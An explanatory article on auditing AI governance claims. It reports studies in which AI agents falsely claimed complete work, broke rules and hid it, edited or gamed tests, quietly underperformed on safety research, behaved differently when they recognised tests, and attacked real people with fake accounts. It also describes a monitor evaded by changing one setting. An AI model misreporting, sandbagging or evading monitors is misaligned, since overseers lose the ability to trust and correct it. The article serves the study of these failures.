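# Independent verification of claims that AI governance works

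## What it means to claim that AI governance works

AI governance is the set of rules, controls, oversight and decision procedures that people use to keep an AI system's conduct within stated limits. A control is one specific measure, ranging from a dialogue box that asks a programmer to approve a command before the system runs it to a company's review of a new model before release. AI companies often say that their controls work, and most of the evidence comes from those companies or from the AI systems themselves. Outside checks are only beginning. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

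AI governance constrains both an AI system and the company that develops or operates it. The governed system is the AI model together with the software that runs it. Many governed systems are now agents, meaning the model takes actions, such as running commands, sending email and changing files, as well as giving answers. The company is either the developer that trains the model or the operator that puts it to use, and one firm is often both. An auditor checks a claim about the system or the company, and the auditee is whoever made the claim.

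The system and the company can fail separately. An agent might follow all its rules in a month when managers skip the release review, or delete a customer's database while managers follow every procedure. The obstacles to checking them also differ. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six governance arrangements. At one end is COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, which a court could fix by ordering disclosure. At the other end are the most capable current models, which can detect a test and behave differently during it. Rost argues that disclosure does not fix this, even when it includes the model's internals and training logs. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but documents and interviews are very useful for checking a company and much less useful for checking a model.

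Checking the model alone would not be enough either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to examine the whole company, partly because a model that the company uses only internally can still do harm.

### Three meanings of "effective"

Financial auditors use two tests to decide whether a control works. They come from *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, issued by the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. A control has design effectiveness if it would prevent or catch serious errors when competent people operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if competent people do operate it that way. Computer security adds another test. The glossary entry for *security control assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, includes the question of whether controls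 are "producing the desired outcome". In AI governance this is outcome effectiveness, meaning that harm fell because of the control.

A human approval step shows how these come apart. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asked users for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. The design is sound on paper. A user who reads each command and refuses the dangerous ones will stop them. (It would be unsound if the box left out the part of the command that does the damage, since even an attentive user would then approve it.)

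Whether these prompts work in practice is a separate question. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of them. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor, gave them programming work, and partway through each session replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

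Anthropic produced these figures itself and published them to explain why it was replacing the approval step with an automatic check called auto mode. The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code was at risk, which may have made them careless. The lack of risk does not explain the decline over long sessions as easily, because it was the same for testers who met the dangerous command early and those who met it late.

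Whether the approval step "operated" depends on how the company defined the control in writing. If the control is "a user clicks approve before each command runs", it operated almost perfectly, and the log of clicks would confirm that, but if it is "a user reviews each command", it failed about six times in seven. The PCAOB insists on competent performance, which suggests the stricter definition is the right one.

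Even if every user read every prompt, harm might not fall. The agent may rarely have attempted anything dangerous, leaving little to prevent. Or the prompts may work well where they are used, but users may tire of reading them and move their work to where there are none. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts. It also found that Gusto, one of its customers, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing engineers to bypass the checks.

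### The missing comparison

Saying that a control reduced harm means that H₁, the harm that occurs with the control in place, is less than H₀, the harm that the same work would have caused without it. The effect of the control is H₀ − H₁. An evaluator with good records can count H₁ but has to estimate H₀ from a comparison group, because nobody observes it.

A clean record is weak evidence that a control works. If no harm occurred with the control in place, the control may have prevented a great deal of harm, or there may have been none to prevent. The PCAOB takes the same view of financial controls. A company's controls can have a material weakness even in a year when its financial statements contain no material error, because the severity of a weakness depends on whether the controls could reasonably fail, not on whether an error has already got through.

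Anthropic also published data from real use. From May to June 2026, it had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. The model found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These percentages cover only flagged sessions. The gap is large, but this was not a randomised trial, and the two groups may have differed in the work they did and in how careful they were. Both groups also had some control in place, so the comparison can help show which control is better, but not how much harm the approval step prevented compared with no step at all.

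*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) illustrates a better record with two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and report the same 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model at random across its departments or patients, so it can compare results with the old standard of care, and it logs each case in which a doctor overrules the model. Hospital B let doctors use the model as they liked and kept only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can defend its decision to use the model, and Hospital B cannot fix this later because it never recorded the necessary data. Srivastava and Sah associate causal evidence mostly with investment decisions, and think that deciding whether a system may operate depends mainly on stress tests and similar checks. That is reasonable for judging whether a system is acceptable, but a company that says its control made the system safer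 is making a causal claim and needs causal evidence to support it.

### What companies claim

Five kinds of claim come up again and again.

- The company followed its safety framework. A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do about them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish one and keep to it. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 commits it to rating each new model from one to three in four risk categories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such ratings, which a watchdog group, the Midas Project, considers a breach of the law. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.
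- A safeguard blocks misuse. Anthropic commissioned a firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack its agent with malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against models running auto mode. But with the extra safeguards off, only 0.09% succeeded on average. Nearly all the resistance in this test came from the models, and very little was left for the safeguard to add.
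- Every action leaves a log entry. Microsoft states that its system automatically generates audit logs when a user interacts with its Copilot assistant, including references to the files Copilot accessed. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a flaw that reportedly let users have Copilot summarise files with no log entry at all. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 and reportedly chose not to tell customers. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) documents another gap, in the logging of administrators' actions. Microsoft repaired that one by October 2025, and it then partly came back.
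- A monitor catches misconduct. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions to test Anthropic's automatic check. After improvements the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That figure pools attacks Anthropic had studied with attacks it had never seen, and Anthropic itself warns against treating it as the miss rate in real use.
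- A model is safe to release. OpenAI wrote of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, that it had evaluated the model under its Preparedness Framework and that the model did not reach "High" capability in cybersecurity. This is a claim about a threshold that OpenAI chose. The step from there to "safe" rests on the threshold being in the right place.

Whether such claims are generally true is an open question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists evidence gaps that include how far companies meet their voluntary commitments and how robust safeguards are in practice.

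### Auditable claims

Some of these disputes are about what a rule requires, which no amount of data can settle. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote that it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project held that the company's framework required more safeguards. OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards applied only to models that can also work alone for long periods, but Fortune (2026) reported that it conceded the wording was "ambiguous".

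*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a test from accounting. Before accepting an engagement, professionals who follow the international assurance standard ISAE 3000 check whether suitable criteria exist and whether they can obtain the necessary evidence. Similarly, Zhao considers a claim about an AI agent auditable when the necessary records are obtainable and the claim's maker has specified four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

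Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the auditor can establish from the records that an action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the record where the missing item should appear must be complete. The claim is supported if the auditor has evidence that the records captured every action in scope and if each of those actions met the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

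"Our agent is safe" fails before the auditor opens a file, because it specifies none of the four. Take an imaginary firm whose agent maintains a database. Its first attempt at a better claim might be "our agent never deletes customer data without permission". That at least describes a kind of action. It does not specify whose permission counts, which deletions and which months the claim covers, or where an auditor should look. A version that passes looks like this:

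| Element | The firm's claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Deletion policy, version 2: an engineer must approve the exact text of each command that deletes customer data before the agent runs it |
| Actions and period | Every such command that the agent ran from 1 to 30 November 2026, through an account nobody else uses |
| Records and writers | The deletion log, which the database writes, and the approval log, which a separate server writes. Neither the agent nor the team that runs it can edit them |
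| Decision rule | Contradicted if the agent made a deletion for which a complete approval log has no earlier matching approval. Supported if the deletion log is complete and every deletion has such an approval. Otherwise undecidable |

The finished claim is much narrower than the slogan. It covers only whether the approval step operated. It does not cover leaked data, bad code, whether the engineers understood what they approved, or whether fewer customers lost data as a result. A firm that wants to claim that fewer customers lost data can make that auditable too, but it has to fix a comparison in advance, for instance between teams randomly chosen to get the approval step first and teams that had to wait for it.

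Zhao's rule is also strict, since one unapproved deletion among a million contradicts the claim, while the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations. A company that expects occasional failures can write a tolerated rate into its claim before the audit, which is more honest than deciding afterwards that a breach was immaterial. Both approaches require less evidence to show that a control failed than to show that it worked. Zhao has so far applied the method only to a constructed case about a firm whose staff supposedly approve every external email, so nobody knows how often real audits would end in "undecidable".

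### Who checks, and who relies on the answer

OpenAI's statement that it is confident of complying with SB 53 is a self-attestation, meaning the company vouches for its own compliance. Company testing goes further because it produces data. Readers can criticise the design of Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, for example, but Anthropic still chose what to measure and what to publish.

In an outside evaluation, somebody other than the developer runs or designs the tests. Apollo Research kept one set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, so Anthropic could not tune its check against them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research and three other organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. But outside involvement does not by itself amount to a check on the company. The Frontier Model Forum,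 an industry body of AI developers, notes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that developers may use outside assessors simply for expertise or extra labour.

An audit checks whether the facts match a claim or a standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly distinguishes audits, which check a claim that somebody is already making, from testing, which generates evidence about what a model does. Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor of a leading developer needs access to non-public information, and they propose four levels of assurance because some audits take far more on trust than others. Verification is independent only if the claimant controls neither the evidence nor the judgement. Governments seldom require this. Of the 136 provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction survey, 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow assessment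 by an independent third party, with some overlap.

People who rely on claims that AI governance works need to know different things. A regulator enforcing SB 53 needs to know whether the company did what its framework says, which is a question of operation. An insurer needs to know how much harm to expect, and Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers exclude AI-related harm because the risks are so poorly characterised. Corporate buyers and government agencies mostly lack the staff to test a model themselves, and ordinary users have even less information to judge by. If none of them can tell a checked claim from an unchecked one, a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one and spend less on keeping them.

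## Why an AI system's account of its own conduct is weak evidence

When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes a report of what it did, including which files it read, which tests passed, and whether anyone approved the risky steps. These reports take almost no effort to produce and exist for every task, so it is easy to rely on them as evidence that the agent followed its rules. The system under scrutiny also supplies the evidence when a company asks it how it behaves, watches it in a test, or has it help with the research behind the company's safety claims.

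An AI system's account of its own conduct may be false because the system made a mistake, such as miscounting files. Training may also have shaped it to write reports that look like success, because graders gave such reports high marks. Or it may be deceiving someone, with the right information available to it but a false account given to get some result. The cause matters to an auditor. Random mistakes are manageable, since checking a few hundred reports shows how common they are. Errors that come from training tend to overstate success and are probably worst where the work is hardest. Deception could depend on who is looking, in which case the reports an auditor checks are poor evidence about the rest. Most research so far can establish that an account was false, but very little can establish why.

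### False reports

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents tell the truth about how much they have read. They gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a set of mathematical proofs. The jobs were long but feasible, with all the files fitting into what each model can take in at once. The prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The researchers then searched the transcript, the record of everything the agent did and saw, for traces of each file. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the model.

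By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. An agent that skips a file can still admit it, and in 152 of the 774 incomplete runs (19.6%) it did. In 409 (52.8%) the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in 213 (27.5%) it made no such claim but did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both of these kinds of report misleading. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

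Models mislead in different ways. All 36 of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports contained an outright false claim, but only 8 of the 62 from xAI's Grok 4.6 did. An auditor who checked only whether the sentences in a report were true would rate Grok far too favorably.

The false claims also hid problems in the work. Each job contained one to four planted defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed more (77%), but they had warned the user. In a further experiment, requiring agents to delegate parts of the job to subordinate agents increased the number of files read, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading, depending on the model.

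The 67.9% is not a rate for everyday work, because Smyth and colleagues made the jobs large and tedious when simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mostly against Claude Opus, which may have made Claude look worse. Their method assumes that the transcript is genuine. It usually is, but some of the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 falsified parts of theirs.

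*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary work, using recorded conversations between programmers and their agents. It compares 435 work reports from randomly chosen sessions with the record of the work before each report. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the record could support. Some of the unsupported claims may have happened to be true.

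Outright invention seems rare. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Only 13 misstated whether or when the agent had done something, or what that action had changed. In 69%, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the requested change never arrived. Another reported 14 items on a to-do list that had ten. Both read like ordinary errors. The high share of overstatements is weaker evidence of a bias towards claiming success than it looks, because the sample contains only claims that users disputed, and few users complain that an agent did more than it said.

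### Reports after a broken rule

For anyone checking governance, the important reports are those an agent writes after breaking a rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 scenarios in which an agent cannot finish its task without breaking a rule, set in seven imaginary organisations with staff directories, internal documents and working tools. For example, a payment needs two signatures but has only one, and everyone else who could sign is away. The agent can either stop and say so, or break the rule and finish.

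Twelve openly available models went through the scenarios. When the rule was in an internal document, they broke it in 32.2% of runs on average. This rose to 43.6% when the software told the agent to see the task through and sent it back to work each time it stopped. Ignorance does not explain this, because in 98.3% of the document cases under this pressure the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. (When the user stated the same rule directly, the agents broke it in only 8.5% of runs, even under pressure.)

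Lee and colleagues then had a model classify the final reports from 178 of the violations. In 60, the agent falsely reported that it had complied. In 49, it described the action without calling it a violation, and in 2 it left the violation out. It disclosed the violation in the other 67, usually with a justification. One agent sent a public status update to more than 6,000 subscribers without the required sign-off, then listed the update as a draft awaiting sign-off. Another submitted a regulatory return with a false note that the chief financial officer had approved it by email.

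The models that broke the rules most also disclosed their violations least, which makes any ranking based on self-reports unreliable. The six models with the highest violation rates disclosed the violation in 24 of 119 reports, and the other six did so in 43 of 59. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of runs under pressure and disclosed 3 of its 20 sampled violations. DeepSeek V4 Pro broke them in 14.4% and disclosed 8 of 13. If those small samples are representative, an auditor who counted only disclosed violations would estimate violation rates of roughly 13% and 9%, although the measured rates differ sixfold.

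Qwen 3.8 27B made no false claim of compliance in ten sampled violations, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made none in five. The samples are small, but they show that a model can break a rule and still admit it. The study covered no proprietary models and sampled only tasks on which the pressure had led the agent to break a rule. It can show that a report was false and that the agent had seen the rule, but not that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

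### What models say they do

An easier way to assess a model is to ask it how it usually behaves. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, tested this on harmless habits, such as when an agent asks the user a question, whether it states its assumptions and whether it suggests next steps. They observed models on 86 everyday tasks and identified each model's most common behaviour for each of 23 habits. Then they gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice questionnaire about the same habits, asking every question ten times with the options shuffled.

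The models' answers matched their most common behaviour on an average of 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest at 69.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to chance at 34.8%. A model gains little by lying about when it searches the web, so the errors look like poor self-knowledge. Even an honest model may therefore describe its own habits inaccurately.

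The gap can be much wider where rules are involved. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave each of seven models 200 written dilemmas. Each dilemma offered an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing software test as skipped to make the results look clean. They then gave the models 20 small programming tasks, each run under six conditions. Every task had a written specification and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. A model could pass all five tests only by breaking the specification or by editing the test file, which the instructions forbade. The honest course was to leave one test failing and tell the user.

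| Model | Chose the shortcut in 200 dilemmas | Cheated in 120 task runs | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 103 | 19 of 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 83 | 70 of 83 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 | 120 | 0 of 120 |

These five models gave almost identical answers. GPT-5.6 Sol gave moral reasons for 88 of the 100 refusals it wrote while imagining itself with human impulses, but then cheated in 86% of the task runs. It often reported, truthfully, that all five tests passed, but left out the cheating, which the user needed to know about.

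"Cheating" may be a harsh word for some of this, because the agents had conflicting instructions to follow the specification and to get every test to pass. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs. Much of the misconduct was therefore a way of resolving unclear instructions. But that does not explain why so many agents did not disclose how they had resolved them, and a company that relied on the questionnaire would have expected neither the cheating nor the silence.

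The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a more serious case by accident in July 2026 while measuring how well AI agents can hack. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations. Willison, a programmer who quotes the technical paper on his blog, reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

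AISI was unsure whether the model had recognised that its targets were real. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The attack rate did not fall. Yet when AISI asked separately about such an attack, the model often said it would be harmful.

There are at least two possible explanations for the replays. The model may not have believed what it was told, since a tester might also say "this is real" in a test. Or the process that produces its sensible answers to questions may have little influence on what it does halfway through a task. The replays do not show which explanation is right. Anyone who had interviewed Mythos 5 about attacking strangers would probably have been reassured, and neither explanation helps a company that wants to prove by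 interview that its model respects a limit.

### Behaviour under test

Testers can rely on a model's behavior instead of its own account only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Models have been getting better at spotting tests. In 2025 Apollo Research measured how often two OpenAI models explicitly reasoned about being evaluated, before and after training meant to make them less deceptive. The share of samples rose from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. The training also reduced misbehaviour, but Apollo warned that part of the improvement could be due to the models recognising tests. The rise does not depend on safety training, since OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as their ordinary capabilities training went on.

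By 2026, leading models were recognizing when they were being tested, and this was interfering with their evaluations. The news site Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentions being tested far more often in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so it may notice tests more often than it mentions them. Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, concluded that this made its own tests "somewhat useless", in Transformer's words.

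After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in real use, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This may be a large improvement, or Astra may have recognised that it was being tested, because the test was modelled on a famous incident. Reading Astra's reasoning would be the natural way to find out, but OpenAI says that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning when testers instruct them to. OpenAI also says that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests, but Astra may have recognised those tests too.

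A clean test result is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. If an evaluator runs *n* tests and sees no violation, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible violation rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/*n*. So 300 clean runs suggest a true rate below 1%. But suppose the model recognises the test in a share *r* of the runs, and always behaves when it does. Then only the other *n*(1 − *r*) runs are evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the limit on its violation rate in that case becomes 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). If *r* is 90%, only 30 of the 300 runs count, and the true rate could be 10%. If the model recognises every test, the result sets no limit. Evaluators do not know *r*, and counting how often the model mentions a test gives them only a minimum for it.

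That calculation assumes the worst about the model. A system that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, and the best evidence that some do is indirect. In half of their programming runs, Ozer and Nti told the agents that a human auditor would review every change to a file. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the notice and in 26 of 60 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate fell from 97% to 75%, while the rates for DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini changed little or not at all. The effect across the original five models was not statistically significant after the planned correction, and the breakdown by model was not planned in advance, so these figures need repeating. If they hold up, then for some models announcing an audit changes the conduct that the audit is meant to measure. A company could use that effect as a control by always announcing audits, but it would be a mistake to estimate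 unaudited conduct from audited runs.

The bias can also run the other way, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may do things it would never do if it thought the situation was real. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A violation in a test is therefore not always representative of a model's conduct either. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower rate may not mean that their conduct has improved.

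### AI systems that produce the evidence

Besides studying their models, developers increasingly use them to write evaluations, search logs and carry out safety research. If a model does this work badly, its developer may conclude that there are no problems when the model has only failed to find them.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives an example. After staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research on making models more capable. It completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. It did not say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect this. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, showed essentially no gap.

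The drop came with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks were unpleasant by design, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. A refusal would also have been far more useful as evidence, because it would have shown researchers that the experiment had not taken place, while a plausible failure may lead them to conclude that the method does not work. This is one company's account of one model, on tasks where the model did poorly even without the safety label. The account is more believable because the finding is so unwelcome for the developer that published it.

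Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to search for more break-ins like its four known incidents. An automatic scan first looked for signs of internet access in Anthropic's transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Using a model was sensible because no human team could read that many transcripts. But the failure to find others is reassuring only if Claude rarely misses incidents involving Claude. Finding all four known incidents is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence, and Anthropic knew about these four before the search began.

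Outside researchers depend on the same models. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether reports, including those of other Claude models, claimed a complete review. Ozer and Nti used GPT-5.6 Sol to help judge the honesty of reports, including its own. The most important measurements in both studies did not need a model's judgment, because one program counted the files and another checked whether the code passed the faulty test. Ozer and Nti also counted a verdict on honesty only if a second model, from a company outside the study, agreed.

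### Mistake, training or deception

The evidence that training causes AI systems to overclaim is only suggestive. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI traced o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. They suggest two ways this could happen. A grader who sees only the final report may mark down an agent for admitting a gap, so the agent learns to hide gaps. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agent always finished them, so it never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. The problem would then appear only later, on long and tedious jobs. Both explanations fit the overclaiming results, but the experiment didn't test either of them.

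OpenAI tried to fix o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet 93.6% of the incomplete reviews from the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. Either the fix did not carry over from impossible tasks to merely boring ones, or later training undid it.

Ozer and Nti could read each agent's reasoning or a summary of it, so they come closer to showing what the agent had worked out before it wrote its report. Two AI judges examined 467 runs in which an agent had cheated. In 454 runs, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the specification, and in 163 it considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice. In 159 runs, about a third, the agent recognised the conflict but either left it out of the report or described its code as following the specification. Gemini 3.6 Flash accounted for 98 of those runs and Kimi K3 for none.

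Mistakes cannot explain those 159 reports, since the agent had the correct information when it wrote them. Whether they count as deception depends on how much intent the word requires. A model that learned in training to write cheerful summaries would produce many of the same reports without aiming to mislead the reader. An agent's reasoning about whether a reviewer will notice is harder to explain that way, but Ozer and Nti's figures do not show how often such reasoning led the agent to stay silent.

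The clearest case of deliberate deception in this material is Mythos 5's use of fake accounts, since a fake account exists only to make someone believe a falsehood. Anthropic called that conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But the model tried to fool a stranger, not the people overseeing the test. Astra's invented obstacles are closer to what auditors fear, because the model misled the people who relied on its work, and only on one subject. OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for results, but did not find the exact cause.

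### Signs of improvement

The same programming tasks also provide the best evidence that models are becoming more honest. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (Ozer, Demir and Akbas, 2026) covers 44 versions of six model families, released between March 2025 and October 2026, each of which made 60 attempts. Seven of the versions were in the earlier study, whose runs the new paper reuses for them. Overall, the agents cheated 64% of the time, but versions released before July 2026 averaged well over 70%, and those released from July onwards averaged 45%.

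Cheating fell abruptly between some versions. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of its runs, its successor Claude Opus 5 in one run out of 60, and the next three Claude versions in none. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of its runs, GPT-6 Sol in 57% and GPT-6.1 Sol in none. Among runs without cheating, the share of reports that mentioned the faulty test rose from 55% in versions released before July to 87% in later ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the researchers searched for keywords such as "contradict", and a hand check showed that this missed many honest disclosures.

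Not every model family improved. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, still cheated in 90% of its runs, and only 17% of its reports mentioned the conflict, against 67% for Kimi K3 three months earlier. Ozer and colleagues also accept that newer models may have recognised the tasks as tests. The tasks are not hard to recognise, since each specification comes with one plainly wrong test. If recognition explains part of the decline, some of these models have learned to avoid cheating when they think they are being tested.

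Claude Opus 5 appears in both this study and the one on overclaiming. In the programming tasks it cheated once and told the user about the faulty test in all 60 reports, and no model has a better record of honest reporting. In the file reviews it left files unread in 61 runs out of 100, and in 36 of those it claimed to have read everything. The two results are compatible, because a contradictory test is a striking fact that the model has just encountered, while a file it never opened is easy to overlook. A model's good record on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its reports on another. The record also goes out of date quickly, because the companies in Ozer and colleagues' sample released a new version every few months, and knowing how the rest of a family had behaved was little help in predicting a version the researchers had not yet tested.

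## Conflicts of interest among developers, auditors and governments

People have a conflict of interest when their job is to find the truth but they would gain from a particular answer. Almost everyone who checks AI governance is in this position. Developers want to release their models, auditors want more work, and governments often want the technology. These interests can bias the evidence even if everyone involved is honest.

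### How evidence becomes biased without a lie

Suppose a company has built a filter to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks and plans to release the model on Friday. The filter misses 5% of attacks, but nobody knows this yet.

The team tests the filter with attacks from a public list because they are easy to score. It leaves out attacks that a criminal splits into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts, because these are hard to measure. Both choices are reasonable, but they make the filter look more effective than it is.

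Then the team has to decide when to stop testing. It tries 20 attacks, and one gets through. An engineer investigates, finds a real fault in the test program, fixes it and runs 20 new attacks, all of which the filter stops. Nobody looks for more faults in the program, because there is no failure to explain. A filter that misses 5% of attacks will stop 20 in a row 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If the team allows itself up to four runs of 20 attacks, it has an 83% chance of getting a clean one.

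The team publishes only the clean run because the earlier one used a faulty program. It truthfully reports that no attack succeeded in the final evaluation. The marketing department shortens this to "robust against cyber misuse", which is too vague to call false.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer's internal records may show that its tests used weak attacks or missed part of a monitoring system. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers differ considerably in how they report tests of chemical and biological knowledge, although the results can depend heavily on the testers' choice of prompts and computing power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only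 the one with a positive result. Even full disclosure can mislead if the numbers have little to do with safety, which *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses as "safetywashing".

### What developers have at stake

A bad test result can delay a developer's release and the revenue from it, and it can also create legal trouble. Under SB 53, a company that records that its model has crossed a threshold must do what its safety framework requires. Charnock and colleagues add that a court may be able to demand board minutes and incident reports once the company has shared them with an outside evaluator. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer that such documents not be written. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), developers will probably be reluctant to disclose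 stress tests that reveal weak safeguards. If so, a company's silence about its stress tests is some evidence that its safeguards are weak.

Recent cases show all four kinds of choice, though none of them proves that money decided the matter.

- What to test. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one employee to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so an agent could escape it by changing a single setting. A catch rate measured on the monitored traffic would have looked equally good with or without this hole.
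- When to stop. OpenAI extended an outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in from two days to six, when it could have let the time run out. This is a case of a developer choosing against its apparent interest.
- What to publish. Microsoft reportedly chose not to tell customers about the gap in Copilot's logs.
- How to word it. In the dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence in its framework, and it also got to decide what the sentence meant.

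An overworked team with no financial interest might make the same choices as a team that has one. Outsiders can rarely tell whether financial interest influenced a choice, so most conflict-of-interest rules restrict the positions people may hold instead of judging their motives.

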